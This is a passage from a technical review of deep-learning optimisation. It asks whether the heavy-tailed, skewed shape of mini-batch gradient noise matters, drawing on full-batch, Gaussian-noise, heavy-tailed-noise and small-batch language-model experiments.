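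These runs still used random crops and flips. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered versions of every image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training on this dataset reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD. They also applied the method to four larger or older image networks. It did slightly better than SGD on three of them, and on VGG-16 it reached 93.9% against 94.4%, a difference within the variation between runs.

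Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD. Clipping made training more stable by limiting the length of each step when the full gradient was large; it could not have filtered out sampling noise, because full-batch gradients have none. Most of the original gap was therefore a problem of optimisation. In the comparison by Li, Malladi and Arora, full-batch gradient descent used the learning rate of SGD, so the 14-point gap probably overstates how much noise affects which well-trained solution is reached.

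If a deterministic penalty can replace mini-batch noise, the skewness and kurtosis of that noise can't be necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. They could still improve or harm a network trained with mini-batches.

### Adding heavy-tailed noise

Some methods add heavy-tailed noise on purpose. Gong, Batista and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025), in *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add α-stable noise to every parameter after each gradient step. The index α starts at 1 and rises towards 2, where the noise is Gaussian, as the sharpness of the loss levels off. In a simpler version, α follows a fixed schedule. The strength of the noise also falls over time.

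They tested the method on a three-layer network on MNIST, a small convolutional network on SVHN and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 15 random seeds each. They report test accuracies 5–20% higher than with SGD in the early epochs. The advantage was largest when all weights started at or near zero, a setting in which SGD failed to train.

These gains are hard to attribute to the noise's heavy tails. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero, the gradients of all the weights are also zero, and noise from almost any distribution would get training started. The comparison also focuses on the first few epochs, while most of the theory concerns the solutions that training eventually reaches. A control with Gaussian noise would help, but it can't match the infinite variance of the stable noise. Heavy-tailed noise with finite variance would allow a fair comparison with Gaussian noise of the same variance.

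Gong and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed heavy tail can destabilise training in flat regions, so they make the tail lighter as training proceeds. Wang and Rhee's experiments support this warning, since heavy-tailed noise ruined training unless they clipped the updates. The harm in networks with noisy activations, described earlier, also supports it. Large jumps may help when their length is limited, but there is little evidence that they help without such a limit.

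### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two networks with the same test accuracy can be different solutions. Li, Malladi and Arora's networks, with error rates of 10.6% and 10.7%, could give different answers on up to 21.3% of the test images. Two ordinary SGD runs with different random seeds also disagree, so a useful test would check whether changing the noise increases the disagreement. Wu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Li, Malladi and Arora judge the trained networks by accuracy and do not compare the sharpness of the solutions, the sparsity of the weights or the learned features between SGD and its Gaussian replacement.

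Geiping and colleagues plot the loss around their solutions. Ordinary full-batch training found visibly sharper solutions than SGD, while those from the final version with clipping and the penalty looked similar to SGD's. However, they plot the loss along a random direction, where the curvature is on average the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of parameters, so the plots can easily miss a difference in the few sharpest directions.

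Theory also predicts that some effects of skewness would be too slow to appear in these experiments. If the curvature, the change in lopsidedness and κ₃ all equal 1, the earlier formula for drift along a valley floor implies that skewness needs about 550,000 steps to move the parameters a distance of one at η = 0.8 and B = 125. The runs of Li, Malladi and Arora lasted no more than about 40,000 steps, though the formula is only rough at such a large learning rate. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested Gaussian noise at a batch size below 50. At a batch size of one, the noise would have about seven times the skewness and 50 times the excess kurtosis that it has at 50.

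The experiments also support Gaussian models whose noise has the covariance of mini-batch noise at the current parameters, but not models with one fixed noise level. Because this noise changes in size and direction as SGD's noise does, it can still produce the drift towards flat solutions and the heavy-tailed parameters described earlier. Simpler noise does much worse. When Geiping and colleagues added a basic form of additive noise to full-batch training, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 61.4%, and simple multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.3%.

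All the replacement tests used SGD, in some cases with momentum. When an optimiser clips gradients or uses only their signs, even its average step depends on the shape of the noise, so equal accuracy with Gaussian and mini-batch noise under SGD doesn't imply equal accuracy under those methods.

### Language models

Language models would be a harder test than image models, because their gradient noise is further from Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora left the heavy-tailed noise of BERT to future work. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a transformer language model with Gaussian noise that matches the covariance of the mini-batch noise, though a small study could have escaped notice. SVAG would be a practical way to run such an experiment, because a moderate value of l removes most of the higher moments.

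The closest result is in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026), which studies the optimiser Muon on a frozen six-layer transformer that predicts the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. The experiment stores 8,192 mini-batch gradients for six of the transformer's weight matrices and resamples them with an effective batch size of 64. It then measures how much Muon's nonlinear step adds to the covariance of the accumulated updates, as a ratio that equals one if the step adds nothing. At a momentum of 0.9 or more, Gaussian noise with the measured mean and covariance reproduced this ratio to within 0.012 for every matrix.

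The close match is consistent with the earlier calculation that momentum averages away most of the effect of skewness. But the parameters stay fixed, so the match doesn't show how Gaussian noise would change training. Character-level text also has only a few dozen distinct symbols, so it lacks the tens of thousands of rare tokens that make the noise of larger language models so skewed.

Results from small-batch training are indirect evidence that heavy-tailed noise is not the main reason SGD does worse than Adam on text. If it were, the gap should widen as the batch shrinks, because the noise becomes stronger and usually less Gaussian, but the gap reportedly narrows. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) argues that plain SGD can work at small batch sizes, and that gradient accumulation, which combines several small batches into one update, is wasteful. Ignashin and colleagues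 cite a similar finding by Srećković and colleagues (2025) that the performance of adaptive optimisers approaches that of plain SGD when batches are small enough.

Under the linear scaling rule, the learning rate falls in proportion to the batch size, and every cumulant of the noise accumulated over a given number of examples stays the same, as in the Poisson example. The steps become shorter, however, which reduces the instability at high curvature. The trouble SGD has with large batches of text may therefore come more from long steps than from the shape of the noise. This reasoning is exact only when the learning rate follows the rule, and a learning rate tuned separately for each batch size may not.
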